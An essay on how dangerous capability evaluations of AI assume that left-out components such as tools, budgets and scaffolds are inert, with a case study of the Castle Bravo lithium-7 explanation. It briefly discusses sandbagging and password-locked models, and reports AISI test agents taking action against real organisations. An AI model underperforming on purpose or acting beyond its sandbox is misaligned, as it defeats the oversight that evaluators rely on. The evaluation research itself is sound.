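# Hidden assumptions of inertness in dangerous capability evaluations

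## What a dangerous capability evaluation tests

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Many of the programmes that run these tests began in 2023. As of late 2026, the results influence whether a company releases a model, who gets access to it, and what safeguards the company adds first.

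The tests measure a model's potential to cause harm. Whether harm follows also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which people use the model and any filter on its output, and *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) excludes all of these from its definition of a dangerous capability. The tests also don't show whether a model behaves as its makers intend, which is the subject of alignment evaluations. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a criminal, which is dangerous but not misaligned.

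Most of the tests are tied to commitments that AI companies have made. By the end of 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks built on what Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the company will hold the model back if it needs more time to build them. Such a commitment is of little use unless somebody can find out whether a given model has X.

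### From a harm scenario to a decision

Evaluators start by specifying an attacker, a target and the steps by which the attacker could cause harm. They then look for the steps where real attackers tend to get stuck, since help from an AI model would matter most there. In a cyber scenario, that step might be finding a "zero-day", a software flaw that the defenders do not yet know about. In a biological scenario, it might be skilled handwork in the laboratory. Companies should also write down what they assume about the attacker's tools, skills and resources, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which draws on discussions among the large developers in this industry body.

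Evaluators can't run the real attack, so they substitute safe tasks that share some of its difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes proxy tasks that differ considerably in cost and realism. In the cheapest kind, a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it already considers safe. A "bottleneck assessment" tests one of the difficult steps directly, for instance by checking whether the model can help novices complete a laboratory protocol. In a "threat simulation", people work through a long stretch of the scenario with harmless materials, some with the model and some without, and the evaluators measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

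Karnofsky observed in 2024 that most tests were far easier than anything that could cause a catastrophe. This was defensible at the time, because a model that fails an easy prerequisite will presumably fail the hard task too. That reasoning no longer applies once models pass the easy tests, and they have since passed many. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built progressively harder cyber tests since 2023 to keep pace. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one stage of this work, in April 2026.

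Evaluators then run the model, usually repeating each task several times and reporting a success rate, because a model that solves a task once may fail it on the next try. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, for example, describes how to assign a model a capability level based on its success rate at each level of difficulty.

Evaluators then compare the result with a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a research nonprofit, lists such thresholds among the standard parts of the policies. For cyberattacks, Anthropic's threshold in January 2026 was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Amazon's was the ability to give material help to a moderately skilled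 attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's grasp of the subject, in finding and exploiting valuable new flaws. Words like "significantly" leave a lot to judgement, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, and no single test is likely to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies weigh several kinds of evidence together, but the field has not worked out which combination is enough.

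Developers can release a model without the extra safeguards if it stays below the threshold. If it reaches the threshold, some frameworks prescribe specific safeguards or security measures, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

### The model and the system around it

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. People use it as part of a system, in which surrounding software acts on its output. A system that works in a loop, uses tools and decides for itself how to finish a task is usually called an agent. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, defines the term in roughly this way. A component is anything besides the fixed model that can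 affect what the system achieves. A configuration is the model together with all the components present in a given test or use.

The scaffold, also called a harness, is the program that prompts the model, runs its actions, feeds back the results and decides when to stop. A simple scaffold might show the model an error message and let it try again. Tools are the functions that the scaffold lets the model call, such as a command line or a web browser. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts tests by how much they let the model do, from producing only text, to using a fixed list of tools, to open-ended tool use and long plans with memory. It sorts them this way because a model that is safe when it can only write may become unsafe once it can act.

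The inference budget is how much a model may use when it is run on a task, measured in tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), turns, attempts, time or money. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK institute AISI, reports that no model the institute tested could finish one of its simulated network attacks on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The answer format is the form the reply has to take. Choosing among four options is a different exercise from writing out a laboratory procedure unaided.

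Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data or tasks. CSIS notes that researchers who used AI in 2026 to design working viruses that infect bacteria relied on specially fine-tuned models. Retrieval gives the model outside text while it works, without changing the model itself, as when an agent looks up the manual of the software it is attacking. The test environment is the machines, files and networks in which the model acts. For cyber tests this is normally a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer system in which an agent can run programs without affecting real systems.

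Evaluators adjust these components and the wording of their prompts to get the best performance a model can give, a process called elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without elicitation, evaluators may badly underestimate a model. They can also overestimate it if they tune their set-up on the same questions they use for the reported score. The guide therefore recommends separate sets of tasks for tuning and for the final score.

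### One exercise, setting by setting

Capture-the-flag exercises come from the training of human security specialists. An organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or machine, and a player who produces the string has shown that they got in. Inspect Evals' *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* is an open version of 13 such challenges from Google DeepMind's evaluations. In one, db_3, the model has to find the administrator's password in an application's database.

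The scaffold first sends the model its instructions. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it on an "attacker" machine inside the sandbox. A second machine, the "victim", holds the target. The scaffold sends the output back to the model as the next message, and the model writes another command. This continues until the model submits the flag or reaches a limit. A short program compares the submitted string with the flag, so grading requires no human judgement.

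The challenge itself fixes very little of this. The table lists what the evaluators must settle before they start, with some values in use. These come from the DeepMind suite, from Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, which is a harder collection of challenges, and from a joint exercise by government institutes. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the common baseline agreed on in that exercise.

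| Setting | What the evaluators choose |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and the provider whose computers run it |
| Added training | None, or fine-tuning on similar exercises |
| Safeguards | On, or off to see the full capability |
| Challenges | The whole suite or a selection |
| Instructions | The wording of the prompt, and any hints; four DeepMind challenges point the model to short word lists for guessing passwords |
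| Scaffold | In the DeepMind suite, a basic loop that urges the model on if it gives up |
| Tools | Command line and Python in the joint exercise |
| Outside text | Open internet, a fixed set of documents, or nothing |
| Temperature (how random the output is) | 0.7 in the joint exercise |
| Reasoning effort | Low to high, on models that offer the choice |
| Length of a run | 50 messages in the DeepMind suite, 30 in Cybench, 2.5 million tokens in the joint exercise |
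| Wrong answers before the run ends | 3 in Cybench |
| Separate attempts per challenge | 10 in the DeepMind suite and in the joint exercise |
| Scoring rule | Average success over all attempts, or credit for a single success |
| Sandbox | The type of container, and what the attacking machine can reach |

Some choices that look like bookkeeping, such as the scoring rule, can change an evaluation's result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its average success rate is 10%, but its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. DeepMind's original evaluation gave credit for a challenge if the model solved it at least once in ten attempts. Models commonly solve a challenge on only some attempts. On Intercode, a set of 79 easier challenges, Seah and colleagues found that one of their two models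 solved 45 challenges on some attempts but not others.

Evaluators also make some choices by accident. On 1 May 2026 the maintainers of the DeepMind suite fixed a setting that was meant to limit messages but had instead limited how many answers the model could submit. Four days later they reworded the prompt for the db_3 challenge. It had told models to find the administrator's "password hash", the scrambled form in which systems usually store a password, but the correct answer was the password in plain text. Low scores on db_3 from before the fix may partly reflect the wording.

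Other choices involve a trade-off, and internet access is the clearest case. The UK institute had given its agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to match the conditions of a real attacker. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access, which AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. Such restrictions make a test safer, but they can also remove something that an attacker would have.

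### Who runs the tests, and what hangs on them

Developers test their own models, often before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to release. METR gives agents long, realistic tasks to see how much they can do on their own. The UK government's institute works with its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, which is called CAISI in documents from earlier in 2026 and CAISSI in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In July, the two jointly tested a Chinese model's hacking ability and reported the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both belong to the International Network, along with institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere.

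The White House finalised a voluntary scheme for testing models' hacking powers in August 2026, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House had still not published the scheme in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders had no official text showing what configuration it calls for.

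Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, restrict access to it, add safeguards or delay it, as their frameworks describe. Governments use the results more loosely, to judge how worried to be and whom to warn. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated network in every completed run. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, has told all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risks they face.

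AISI obtained the December result with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns readers not to take the result as a measure of the publicly released versions. AISI qualifies its other scores too. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it estimated an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that a human expert finishes in 16 minutes, but it limited this estimate to tasks like its own, run in its own testing set-up with a cap of 2.5 million tokens.

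The Frontier Model Forum collected six developers' cyber thresholds in January 2026. None mentions a token limit, and only OpenAI's refers to giving the model tools. The thresholds describe what a model can do in the world. An evaluation score comes from one configuration of the model, but it informs a decision about every configuration people will use, including scaffolds that customers write themselves and budgets that no evaluator could afford. To apply the score that broadly, evaluators have to assume that the components they left out, fixed or capped were inert, meaning that changing them would not have raised capability enough to alter the conclusion.

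## What it means to treat a component as inert

Changing almost any part of a configuration may move the score a little, so evaluators who treat a component as inert have to tolerate some change. How large a change they can tolerate depends on the decision they have to make.

### The gain from a component

Take a model M, a task set T, and the rest of the configuration R. Let S be the success rate. The gain from a component c is

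gain(c) = S(M, T, R with c) − S(M, T, R without c)

Let θ be the capability threshold, expressed as a success rate. The component is inert for that decision if

gain(c) < θ − S(M, T, R without c)

The right-hand side is the margin, which is the distance between the measured score and the threshold. If a model scores 20% and the threshold is 50%, the margin is 30 points. A web browser that adds 10 points is then inert, even though it raises the model's score by half. If the model had scored 42%, the same 10 points would have taken it past the threshold.

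The condition means that the score with c stays below the threshold. Stating it in terms of the gain is useful because evaluators often have no score with c for the model in question. They have to guess the gain from an older model or a similar set of tasks, and then ask whether the margin exceeds it.

So no component is inert in general. In *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki discusses a standard example from physics, in which someone can ignore air resistance when predicting the fall of a cannonball but not the fall of a feather. In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, he argues that whether a factor is negligible depends both on facts about the world and on what the model is for. An economist forecasting inflation can ignore foreign trade more safely for the United States than for Finland, and more safely still if the central bank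 will accept a rough forecast.

Whether a component is inert in an evaluation depends on the model, the tasks, the other components and the decision the evaluation informs. A cap of 2.5 million tokens might be inert on short capture-the-flag exercises, but it was not inert on the UK institute's simulated network attack, which no model had finished with fewer than 30 million. A tool that raises a score from 20% to 35% is inert for a company with a threshold of 50% but active for one with a threshold of 30%.

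Real thresholds are harder to work with, because companies write them in words. Until somebody decides which score on which tasks corresponds to "significantly enhance", there is no margin to compare a gain with. Koobs and Koning, two researchers at Erasmus University Rotterdam, discuss the same difficulty in statistics. A margin that is too large makes a verdict of "negligible" mean little, while one that is too small may require an impractical amount of data. Choosing the margin after looking at the data makes the test invalid. An evaluator makes this mistake if they find a gain of 12 points and only then decide that 15 would be tolerable.

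Chance also affects the measured gain. DeepMind's suite has 13 challenges with ten attempts at each. If all 130 attempts are independent and equally difficult, a score of 20% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5. A measured gain of 5 points is then compatible with anything from a small loss to a true gain of about 15. The true gain could therefore exceed a margin of 6 points, though it is very unlikely to exceed one of 30. To allow for this, evaluators may set a tolerance well below the full margin and call a component active if its measured gain exceeds the tolerance.

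### Four ways to treat a component as inert

The simplest way to treat a component as inert is to leave it out. Evaluators do this when they run an agent in a sandbox without internet access, or have it work alone even though a real attacker would help it. They assume that the missing component would have added less than the margin.

Evaluators can also fix a component at a default, such as a temperature of 0.7 or a basic scaffold. This assumes that no other available setting would have done much better, which is harder to check because there may be hundreds of other settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic papers that test language models, cites 2025 work in which the ranking of leading models on mathematical problems changed with the random seed, the prompt formatting and even the hardware.

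Evaluators who set a cap, such as Cybench's limit of 30 messages, are assuming more specifically that the capability curve, which plots performance against the budget, has nearly levelled off by that point. Their failed runs offer some evidence on this. The cap may be too low if most of the failed agents were still making progress when they hit it. If most had given up with budget to spare, raising the cap would probably not have helped, at least with that scaffold.

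The fourth way is to vary a component without reporting it. Suppose half the runs used high reasoning effort and succeeded 40% of the time, while the other half used low effort and succeeded 10% of the time. If the evaluators publish only the overall success rate of 25%, readers cannot tell that the model reaches 40% at high effort. Academic papers often omit this kind of information. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

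Unreported variation can also distort comparisons between models. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the standard formula for what happens when an analyst fits a straight line and leaves out a variable that matters:

error in the slope = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

Here X₁ is the variable in the analysis, X₂ is the one left out, and β₂ is the true effect of X₂. For example, X₁ could be the model's generation and X₂ its budget in millions of tokens. If each new generation gets a million more tokens than the last, the fraction equals 1. If each extra million adds 4 points, the analyst attributes to each new generation 4 points that came from the budget. The models then seem to improve faster than they do, and the budget appears to have no effect.

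### What evaluators may mean by leaving something out

"We tested the model without internet access" can mean several things, which a distinction from the philosophy of economics helps to separate. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that a theory's assumptions may be unrealistic as long as its predictions are good. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has almost no effect on what is being studied. A domain assumption states where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption is a temporary simplification used to develop the theory.

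Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, sets out three meanings of Musgrave's example sentence, "assume that the budget is balanced". An economist might mean that it makes no detectable difference whether the government balances its budget, that the theory holds only for governments that do balance it, or that they will add unbalanced budgets to the theory later.

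An evaluator who tests a model without internet access could likewise mean that access would have made little difference, that the result holds only for models without access, or that tests with access will come later. The inertness assumption is the first meaning, a negligibility assumption. The UK institute expressed the second, a domain statement, when it limited its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to its own testing set-up and a fixed number of tokens.

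A domain statement is easier to defend but supports fewer conclusions. If a company offers a model only through its own product, with no web access, a test without web access may cover all the use the company permits. Once the model can be downloaded freely, no one can keep it within the tested domain, so the developer needs the stronger claim that the missing components would not have mattered.

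Musgrave also conjectured that assumptions change type under criticism, and that people miss the change unless they distinguish the types. A theorist first says that a factor is negligible, then says that the theory applies only where the factor is absent, and finally calls the assumption a simplification. Sometimes this is how science progresses. Caamaño Alegre gives the example of Newton, who at first neglected the planets' pull on one another. When astronomers' observations became more precise, Newton treated the omission as a first step and worked out the corrections.

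With evaluations, the opposite change is more worrying. The evaluators write "in this configuration", and a later reader drops the phrase and concludes that the model can't do the task. This might be common, judging by academic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts they audited stated conclusions about "AI" in general, although each paper had tested particular models in particular set-ups. Those papers are mostly from fields such as medicine and law, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to dangerous capability evaluations, whose authors may be more careful.

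### Hidden and declared assumptions

An inertness assumption is hidden if the conclusion needs it but the evaluators neither state nor test it. Mäki similarly distinguishes silent omissions from explicitly stated idealizations. For example, economists now usually state the assumption that a country has no foreign trade, but they tend to leave out considerations of fairness without saying so. Readers can question the stated assumption much more easily than the unstated one.

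*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) is an example of an open declaration. The study used a single scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It warns that other scaffolds can shift scores substantially and that its results are a conservative lower bound on what larger budgets can achieve. This is good practice, but it limits how anyone can use the results. A lower bound of 20% can show that a model has passed a threshold of 15%, but not that it is below a threshold of 50%.

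Declarations can also be too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use fine-tuning, multi-agent set-ups and whatever tools work best, with effort scaled to the resources of likely attackers. The assessors gave this 75% for matching the efforts of attackers, but they wanted to know what resources the developer had in mind and how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

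No evaluator could declare every component they treat as inert. Friedman made fun of a completely realistic theory of the wheat market, which would have to include the colour of the traders' eyes. He also saw that one can only learn that a trader's costs matter and eye colour doesn't by comparing predictions made with and without each factor. Likewise, evaluators' conclusions depend on the inertness of countless things, such as the names of the files in the sandbox, and they can only find out whether a given component is inert by changing it and running the test again. In practice they have to pick the components that could plausibly raise capability and test those. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, accepts that any model unavoidably leaves out a great deal without saying so.

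### Two components that matter only together

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer must add stronger safeguards if its model succeeds at 50% of a set of hacking tasks. With a plain command line and a small budget, the model scores 20%, which leaves a margin of 30 points. The evaluators add a debugger and other specialist tools, and the score rises to 25%. They then remove the tools, give the model ten times the budget, and get 23%. Both gains are far smaller than the margin, and the evaluators report that neither component matters.

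| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain command line | 20% | 23% |
| Specialist tools | 25% | 55% |

If the two gains added up, the model would score 28% with both components. It actually scores 55%, which is 35 points above the original score and past the threshold. The interaction between the components is 35 − 5 − 3 = 27 points. With a large budget but no debugger, the model might spend its extra turns on variations of the same failed guess. With a debugger but a small budget, it might find the flaw in the program but run out of turns before it can exploit it.

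The evaluators correctly found that each component was inert in the original configuration. But they were wrong to treat those two findings as evidence about a configuration they had never run. Once the tools are in place, the score is 25% and the margin is 25 points, and the larger budget adds 30, which exceeds the margin. If the evaluators start with the larger budget instead, the margin is 27 points and the tools add 32. In *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, Mäki (2000) added a "joint negligibility" assumption to Musgrave's types, and the evaluators needed an assumption of that kind, covering both components at once.

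Small effects can also build up without such a strong interaction. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if each of nine settings lets a model show 95% of its capability, and the effects multiply, the model shows only 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its full capability. A model that scores 20% would then be capable of about 32%, although correcting any one setting would raise its score by only about a point. They caution that settings aren't independent in practice and that a good choice of one can make up for a poor choice of another.

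Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten components that are each either present or absent give 1,024 configurations, compared with 11 if the evaluators add one component at a time to a baseline. Testing every pair too brings the total to 56. A quicker check is to run one configuration with everything switched on, which would have revealed the danger in the invented example. This works only if no component interferes with another.

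### Other reasons for a misleading score

If a company releases a model after a low score and people then use it for an attack that the evaluation seemed to rule out, a false inertness assumption might be the cause, but so might several other errors. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, first published in 1906. He argued that a physicist can never test a hypothesis by itself, because every prediction also rests on a whole group of other assumptions. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, together with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels them, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that light is slower in water. In Duhem's view, this proved that the system contained an error but did not show where it was.

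Duhem meant the argument for physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* records that he declined to join those who extended it to history and theology. He also never claimed, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later did, that one can keep any statement by adjusting others. But his more modest point applies to evaluations.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient as a whole, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels of a stopped watch and inspect them one by one. An evaluator can often work like the watchmaker, by keeping the model and the tasks and changing only the budget. Karl Popper proposed a similar method in reply to Duhem. As Caamaño Alegre describes it, a scientist can keep the background assumptions, swap in a different main hypothesis, and see whether the evidence now fits. If it does, the background assumptions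 were probably sound. But changing one component at a time would not reveal the fault in the invented example above, because that fault appears only when both components change.

Using a poor proxy task is a different fault from wrongly assuming that a component is inert. Mukundan and colleagues, who write about AI systems that make claims about people, distinguish construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure) from external validity (whether the result extends to the circumstances of use). A poor proxy task is a failure of construct validity. For example, a model might do badly on a multiple-choice virology exam and still be able to coach a novice through laboratory work with the same tools and budget. A false inertness assumption is a failure of external validity because the result doesn't extend to other configurations, even though the tasks may be good.

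Evaluators may also have missed a harm scenario. If nobody thought to test whether a model can talk an employee into handing over a password, changing the scaffold in the other tests would not make up for the omission. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) also lists threat modelling, proxy tasks and elicitation as separate assumptions.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to separate. A model that sandbags has the capability in the tested configuration but doesn't show it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) discusses "password-locked" models, which researchers train to imitate sandbagging by behaving like a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. By the formula, the password is a component with a very large gain, and evaluators who don't know about it have left out an active component. But sandbagging has a different cause, and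 it also needs a different remedy, because extra tokens help little while the model is still holding back.

Models usually score higher on test questions they saw in training. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* mentions this possibility for newer models and a public set of mathematics problems. The likely result is a false alarm, whereas wrongly assuming that a component is inert would give false reassurance. But leaked questions can also make an active component look inert. If a model has memorized the answer, it can answer correctly without a debugger, so adding one seems to make no difference.

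People most often confuse the inertness assumption with the elicitation gap. The gap is the measured rise in score, say from 20% to 45%, when somebody improves the set-up and runs the test again. The assumption comes earlier, when the first evaluators act as if no such improvement would raise the score enough to matter. This 25-point gap would prove them wrong if the threshold were 40%, but not if it were 50%.

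### Hard cases

Under the formula, a component that lowers capability counts as inert because its gain is negative. This is correct when evaluators are deciding whether to add the component, but misleading when it is already part of the test. For example, the misworded prompt for DeepMind's db_3 challenge may have kept scores down. In such cases, the relevant gain comes from removing or replacing the component, so evaluators have to apply the formula to these changes as well as to additions.

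*What Lies Beyond Perception* avoids this complication by explicitly assuming "monotone elicitation". In its formal theory, a system's abilities depend on which situations it can tell apart, and more elicitation adds distinctions without removing any. If real systems worked this way, the configuration with everything switched on would always be the most capable. But they may not, because retrieved documents can distract a model, and a scaffold written for an older model can hold back a newer one.

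Some components help only strong models. A debugger, for example, is useless to a model that can't interpret its output. The formula covers this case because it refers to one particular model. In practice, though, evaluators who found a tool inert for last year's model can't rely on that finding for this year's, so components that once did nothing are likely candidates for retesting.

A component that nobody has invented yet is harder to deal with, because it will have some definite gain that no one can measure today. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point to GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited far more software flaws once Project Naptime introduced a new scaffold than it had in an earlier test. One response is to date the claim, so that it covers only the tools and techniques that exist at the time. This may be enough if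 the developer can test again later and withdraw the model if necessary, but not if people can download the model, because the developer can't take it back when someone writes a better scaffold. Evaluators could also require a wider margin to allow for future techniques. The definition doesn't specify how much wider, so they would have to judge that from how large such gains have been in the past.

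The human user is also a component, because the user is separate from the model and affects what the system achieves. Evaluators who let an agent work alone leave the user out, and those who recruit only students fix the user's skill at one level. Some thresholds specify the user, as Amazon's does with its moderately skilled attacker. The user's skill is then part of the company's question, and evaluators have to match it.

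Studies with human participants, though, often measure a different gain, usually called uplift, which comes from the model itself. Suppose novices complete a task 2% of the time alone and 20% with the model, while experts complete it 60% of the time alone and 70% with the model. The novices get more uplift (18 percentage points against 10), but the experts with the model are far more likely to succeed. Evaluators would therefore underestimate the danger if they tested only experts when the threshold concerns uplift, or only novices when it concerns the success rate that a person and a model can reach together.

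## The Castle Bravo test and the disputed role of lithium-7

The best-known story of a component wrongly treated as inert comes from Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear test that the United States conducted at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The explosion released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), which is still the American record. Planners had expected 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

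The usual explanation concerns the lithium in the fuel, which has two stable isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. Physicists had known since 1935 that neutrons striking lithium-6 produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. According to this account, the designers counted on lithium-6 and treated lithium-7 as inert, but lithium-7 made tritium too, and the extra fuel more than doubled the yield. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives a looser version, in which scientists did not realise how much the lithium fuel as a whole would contribute.

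If this account were right, lithium-7 would be a component whose gain far exceeded any reasonable margin. But two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device, now call the account false. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) accept that the prediction failed badly and that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. They deny that this lack of knowledge explains the failed prediction.

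### What the designers had predicted

The size of the error depends on which prediction one uses. Bates and Chadwick describe the actual yield as roughly twice the calculated yield. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, gives 6 megatons as the maximum predicted yield, which makes the actual yield two and a half times the predicted maximum.

However, *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, reports that the scientists on the task force that ran the test had asked Los Alamos for an upper limit as well as a best estimate. The laboratory replied by radiotelegram on 18 February with a limit high enough to include 15 megatons. It described this as a yield "which is not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". Wellerstein's 6 megatons may therefore be the top of the expected range rather than the worst case.

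The task force based the protection of people on the maximum yield and the protection of equipment on the most probable yield. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, was more cautious. In December 1953, while pressing Los Alamos for an official figure, he had aircraft distances and other safety measures set according to his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself. Ogle could allow for an error of that size without knowing which part of the calculation was wrong.

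### Where the lithium-7 account came from

Bates and Chadwick found the lithium-7 explanation in internal Los Alamos documents and in popular histories, including Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, which quotes the physicist Harold Agnew. Agnew was in the Marshall Islands for the test series and directed Los Alamos in the 1970s, so he is a good witness to what people at the laboratory believed. But lithium-7's share of the yield had to be calculated rather than observed, and the calculations of the time were crude.

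The historian Lorna Arnold made a stronger claim in *Britain and the H-Bomb*, in a passage that a reader quoted to Wellerstein. She wrote that the designers had considered only lithium-6, and that they noticed their mistake and sent a warning that arrived too late. Such a warning would be good evidence for the usual account, because it would show that the designers had found the error before they knew the yield, but the reader had not found it in any other document. Wellerstein also doubted that anyone had simply ignored lithium-7. As he understood it, the designers were unsure how well it would burn and had already planned to test it separately, so they must have made at least preliminary estimates. In his account, they assumed that its contribution would be small.

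The nuclear data of the time made the story easy to believe. Hardly anyone had studied tritium production from lithium-7 before 1953, probably in part because few laboratories had a source of fast enough neutrons. Physicists express how readily a nucleus reacts with neutrons as a cross section, measured in barns or millibarns (thousandths of a barn). On 1 March 1954, the day of the test, a Los Alamos physicist published the first observation of the lithium-7 reaction and estimated its cross section at about 50 millibarns. By July another Los Alamos report had raised the figure to 325, mostly by reanalysing existing measurements. An experiment later that year gave about 300, and the modern value is 302.

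The estimate rose more than sixfold in four months, partly because the physicists changed what they were counting. The March figure covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. Even so, Bates and Chadwick think physicists knew enough about lithium-7 by 1954 to have expected it to produce tritium.

People at Los Alamos therefore saw a yield twice as large as predicted and, soon afterwards, a large correction to a lithium-7 figure that bore on the yield. As Duhem argued, a failed prediction shows only that something in the whole set of assumptions is wrong. Other errors may have gone unnoticed, though it would have been natural to connect the unexpected yield to the one they had found.

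### The recalculation

Bates and Chadwick report that in calculations with modern Los Alamos computer codes, reactions in lithium-7 "did not contribute very significantly to the yield of Bravo". This contradicted the usual account, which they call folklore, so they asked colleagues at Livermore, the country's other main weapons design laboratory, for an independent check. Peter Rambo ran Livermore's codes on the same problem and got similar results.

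A sixfold error in one input can easily have a small effect on the answer. In an invented example, if a calculation puts a component's contribution at 1% of the total and the true contribution is six times as large, the total rises by about 5%. For the same error to double the total, the component would have to account for a much larger share of the original estimate, or trigger something else that added a large amount.

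This leaves the failed prediction unexplained. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the error was elsewhere in the calculations, perhaps in the equations of state, which describe how materials respond to extreme pressure and temperature. They suspect that nobody will ever fully understand the real reason. Few documents from the period explain how the laboratory resolved the discrepancy.

The correction comes from scientists at the laboratory that made the original prediction, who have access to codes and records that Rhodes and Arnold did not. They have no obvious motive for bias, because the correction removes the laboratory's neat excuse without offering another. The agreement between the two laboratories also makes a programming error unlikely, although both presumably relied on much of the same nuclear data and the same description of the device.

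However, outsiders can't check the work. The article spends less than a page on Bravo. It gives no figure for lithium-7's share of the yield and does not say how closely the modern codes reproduce the 15 megatons. It cites an internal Los Alamos report from March 2024 for the calculations, but that report does not appear to be public. The National Security Archive noted in 2014 that the reasons for the miscalculation were still classified. No published rebuttal seems to have appeared, but this is weak evidence for the article's claim because potential critics can't see the calculations. The phrase "not very significantly" also leaves room for a modest contribution from lithium-7.

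Lithium-7 was probably not the main reason for the error. The correction has these gaps, but it is better supported than the account it replaces, which relies on recollection and a coincidence of timing.

### The other Castle tests

Bravo was the first of six explosions in the Castle series. The second, Romeo, took place on 27 March and yielded 11 megatons, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Wikipedia's article *Castle Romeo* gives the yield predicted for Romeo before Bravo as 4 megatons, with a range of 1.5 to 7, and attributes this excess to lithium-7 too.

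Bates and Chadwick discuss only Bravo. Romeo used a different fuel mixture, so their result doesn't settle the matter for that device, and lithium-7 may have contributed more to its yield. But another fault shared by both calculations, such as poor equations of state, would also explain why both yields were far above the predictions. Romeo's excess yield therefore doesn't favour the lithium-7 explanation unless somebody repeats the calculation for Romeo.

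The third test, Koon, failed, yielding only 110 kilotons, less than a hundredth of Bravo's yield. The result persuaded the scientists that another device in the series would not work either, so they cancelled its test. Predictions for these new designs could evidently be too high or too low, and extra fuel from lithium-7 can't explain a yield that was lower than predicted.

### The fallout and a different inertness assumption

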